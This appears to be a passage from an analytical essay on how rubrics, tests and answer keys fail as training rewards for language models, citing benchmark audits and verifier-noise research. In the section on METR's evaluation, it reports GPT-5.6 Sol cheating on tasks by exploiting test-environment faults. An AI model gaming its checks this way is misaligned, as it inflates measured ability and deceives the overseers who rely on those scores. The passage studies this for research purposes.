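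Criteria that named specific facts caught the most errors. In a separate test with highly specific rubrics, the correct answer scored higher than a subtly false one in 79% of the hardest pairs, counting each tie as half a win. When the researchers removed the criteria that checked facts, that figure fell to 66%, and the share of ties rose from 4% to 39%. Adding criteria aimed at the planted errors helped, but the writer had to know about those errors first, and the new criteria also lowered the scores of some original answers.

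Training can make these gaps worse, because the policy gains nothing from qualities the rubric leaves out. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some parts of the rubric score fell during training while the total rose. One of their remedies compares answers on each part separately, which makes it harder for the policy to trade one quality for another. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a simpler approach that removes randomly chosen criteria at every training step, so the policy can't rely as easily on a fixed template. These remedies protect the qualities the rubric already covers, but they don't add checks for facts its writers overlooked.

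### Errors in tests that experts wrote

People have to write programming tests and maths answers too, although these look more objective than rubrics. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real faults in open-source software. OpenAI built it in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of one particular solution and rejected others that worked. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that were not in the instructions.

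The 138 problems were ones that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently. A capable model solves most of the sound problems, so flawed ones should be more common among those it misses, and the rate of flawed problems in the whole benchmark is probably lower. If the other 362 problems had no flaws, about 82 of the 500 would be flawed, or 16%.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by researchers judged 27.4% of its 731 tasks broken, while software engineers judged 34.1% broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests rejected correct work, while others covered so little that an incomplete fix could pass. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, the best models, which passed 80.3%, must have passed some of the broken ones.

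FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult problems by expert mathematicians, had a similar history. Its developer, the research organisation Epoch AI, had second reviewers check a random sample and estimated that about one problem in 20 contained an error. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had found fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the final result from June, which was errors in 42% of problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 of these problems and removed 12. Experts had already peer-reviewed the original problems, so a second human reading was a poor guide to how many errors remained. AI models helped to find many of those errors, which makes this one of the more practical uses of scalable oversight so far.

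### Why the same errors matter in training

All three sets are benchmarks, and their error rates may differ from those of the private tasks developers train on. But training rewards rely on the same kinds of tests and answer keys, and a developer with hundreds of thousands of tasks can hardly have six engineers review each one. Errors in a reward also affect what the model learns, while errors in a benchmark affect only its measured score.

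*Checking the Checkers* (2026) separates false positives, where a check rewards a wrong answer, from false negatives, where it rejects a right one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that simple rules for comparing maths answers often reject correct answers in an unexpected form, while model judges tend to give credit for wrong ones. One remedy is to have a small model review the answers the rules reject.

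*Rate or Fate?* (2026) combines both kinds of error in one number:

J = P(pass | right answer) − P(pass | wrong answer).

Training still improves the model if J is above zero, though more slowly as J shrinks, and makes it worse if J is below zero. A check that passes 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has a J of 0.5, so training with it would still improve the model. In programming experiments with artificial errors, the effect of training changed from improvement to harm at zero, as predicted.

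Random errors do surprisingly little damage. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model's best score on programming tests fell only from 0.892 to 0.869 when both error rates rose from 5% to 30%. At 50%, where the check is no better than a coin toss, the score was 0.781. Most of these figures come from a single run.

An error in an answer key recurs every time the problem is graded. Suppose 10 of 16 answers to a problem are right, 2 match the wrong answer in the key, and 4 are wrong in other ways. The two that match get an advantage of 2.65, and the ten right answers get −0.38, the same as the other four wrong ones. More training on this problem teaches the model the wrong answer. If the model never produces the answer in the key, the problem only wastes compute. J can be well above zero across the training set and still be below zero for particular problems, just as labellers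 can be accurate on average and still miss one kind of mistake.

Overly specific tests can also reward the wrong skill. GPT-5.2 passed 31 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the instructions. OpenAI found signs that the model's training data included information about some of the original fixes. A reward based on such tests would favour remembering or guessing a hidden requirement over writing good software.

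### When a model cheats on the check

A check that works on honest attempts can still fail when a model looks for ways around it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half of the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. The result depended on how METR treated those attempts:

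| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The middle estimate is so uncertain because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

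The largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest, so the automatic scores alone would have greatly overstated the model's ability. METR had to identify the cheating separately. If the same attempts had occurred in training and the check had passed them, each would have earned full reward and become more likely. Rewarding them might also have caused misalignment beyond those tasks, since training on narrow bad behaviour can have that effect.

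METR tested a finished model, so its results do not show that training on verifiable rewards caused the cheating. METR also notes that how prompts and instructions are worded can affect how often a model cheats. The results still weaken the argument that automatic checks avoid the overoptimisation seen with reward models. A fixed rule leaves less room for exploitation than a learned score, but a developer still has to inspect high-scoring outputs to check whether the model did the work.

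### How much work tests and rubrics could cover

Optimists expect developers to write tests and rubrics for most valuable work, one kind of task at a time. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, points out that the common tasks of accountants, analysts and programmers are, by definition, done often. A developer needs at least hundreds of experts to write examples and rubrics for each skill, but can spread the cost over billions of uses. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier, 300 experts working 100 hours each would cost $3 million, or 0.3 cents per use over a billion uses.

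Rubrics have already extended reinforcement learning to more tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that its developers could not build a reliable reward for tasks such as writing, so they relied on human-made examples and kept the reinforcement learning short. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes later work that uses rubrics to train models on open-ended questions. In one study it covers, combining rubrics with verifiable rewards worked better than either alone.

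The first reason for scepticism is that some tasks are hard to anticipate. The same essay accepts that some jobs, including software engineering, bring new problems every day that are far from anything in the training data. A rubric written for last month's problems may lack the criterion that matters for today's. The planted medical errors escaped detection because no criterion covered them.

Long tasks are also harder to train on, because reinforcement learning needs many attempts and each one has to be graded. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1 because the evaluations took too long. If each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers had needed an hour of automatic testing, the tests would have occupied about 600 machines for a year, which a large company could afford. An hour of expert grading for each answer would cost $530 million at the same rate of $100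 an hour. If a business strategy takes five years to succeed or fail, more money or machines wouldn't produce the result in time, so the developer has to reward strategies that look promising to a person or a model.

Some disagreements are about values, and the people who write a rubric decide those in advance, though the disagreements remain. Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models classify the criteria that HealthBench uses across many conversations. The models labelled about 70% of the criteria as normative, meaning that they require a value judgement rather than a check of a fact or procedure, but agreed only moderately on which ones. So even in medicine, rubric writers decide how much caution or reassurance a good answer should contain. Patients might choose differently, and developers would have to ask them to find out.

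Preferences can also reveal what a rubric has left out. Xia and colleagues used an overall preference signal to find qualities that their written criteria missed, and added these to the reward. The resulting models generally gave better answers than those trained on a single reward or on a simple combination of several. This gives developers who switch to rubrics a reason to keep collecting some comparisons, especially on new kinds of tasks, where the criteria are most likely to be incomplete.
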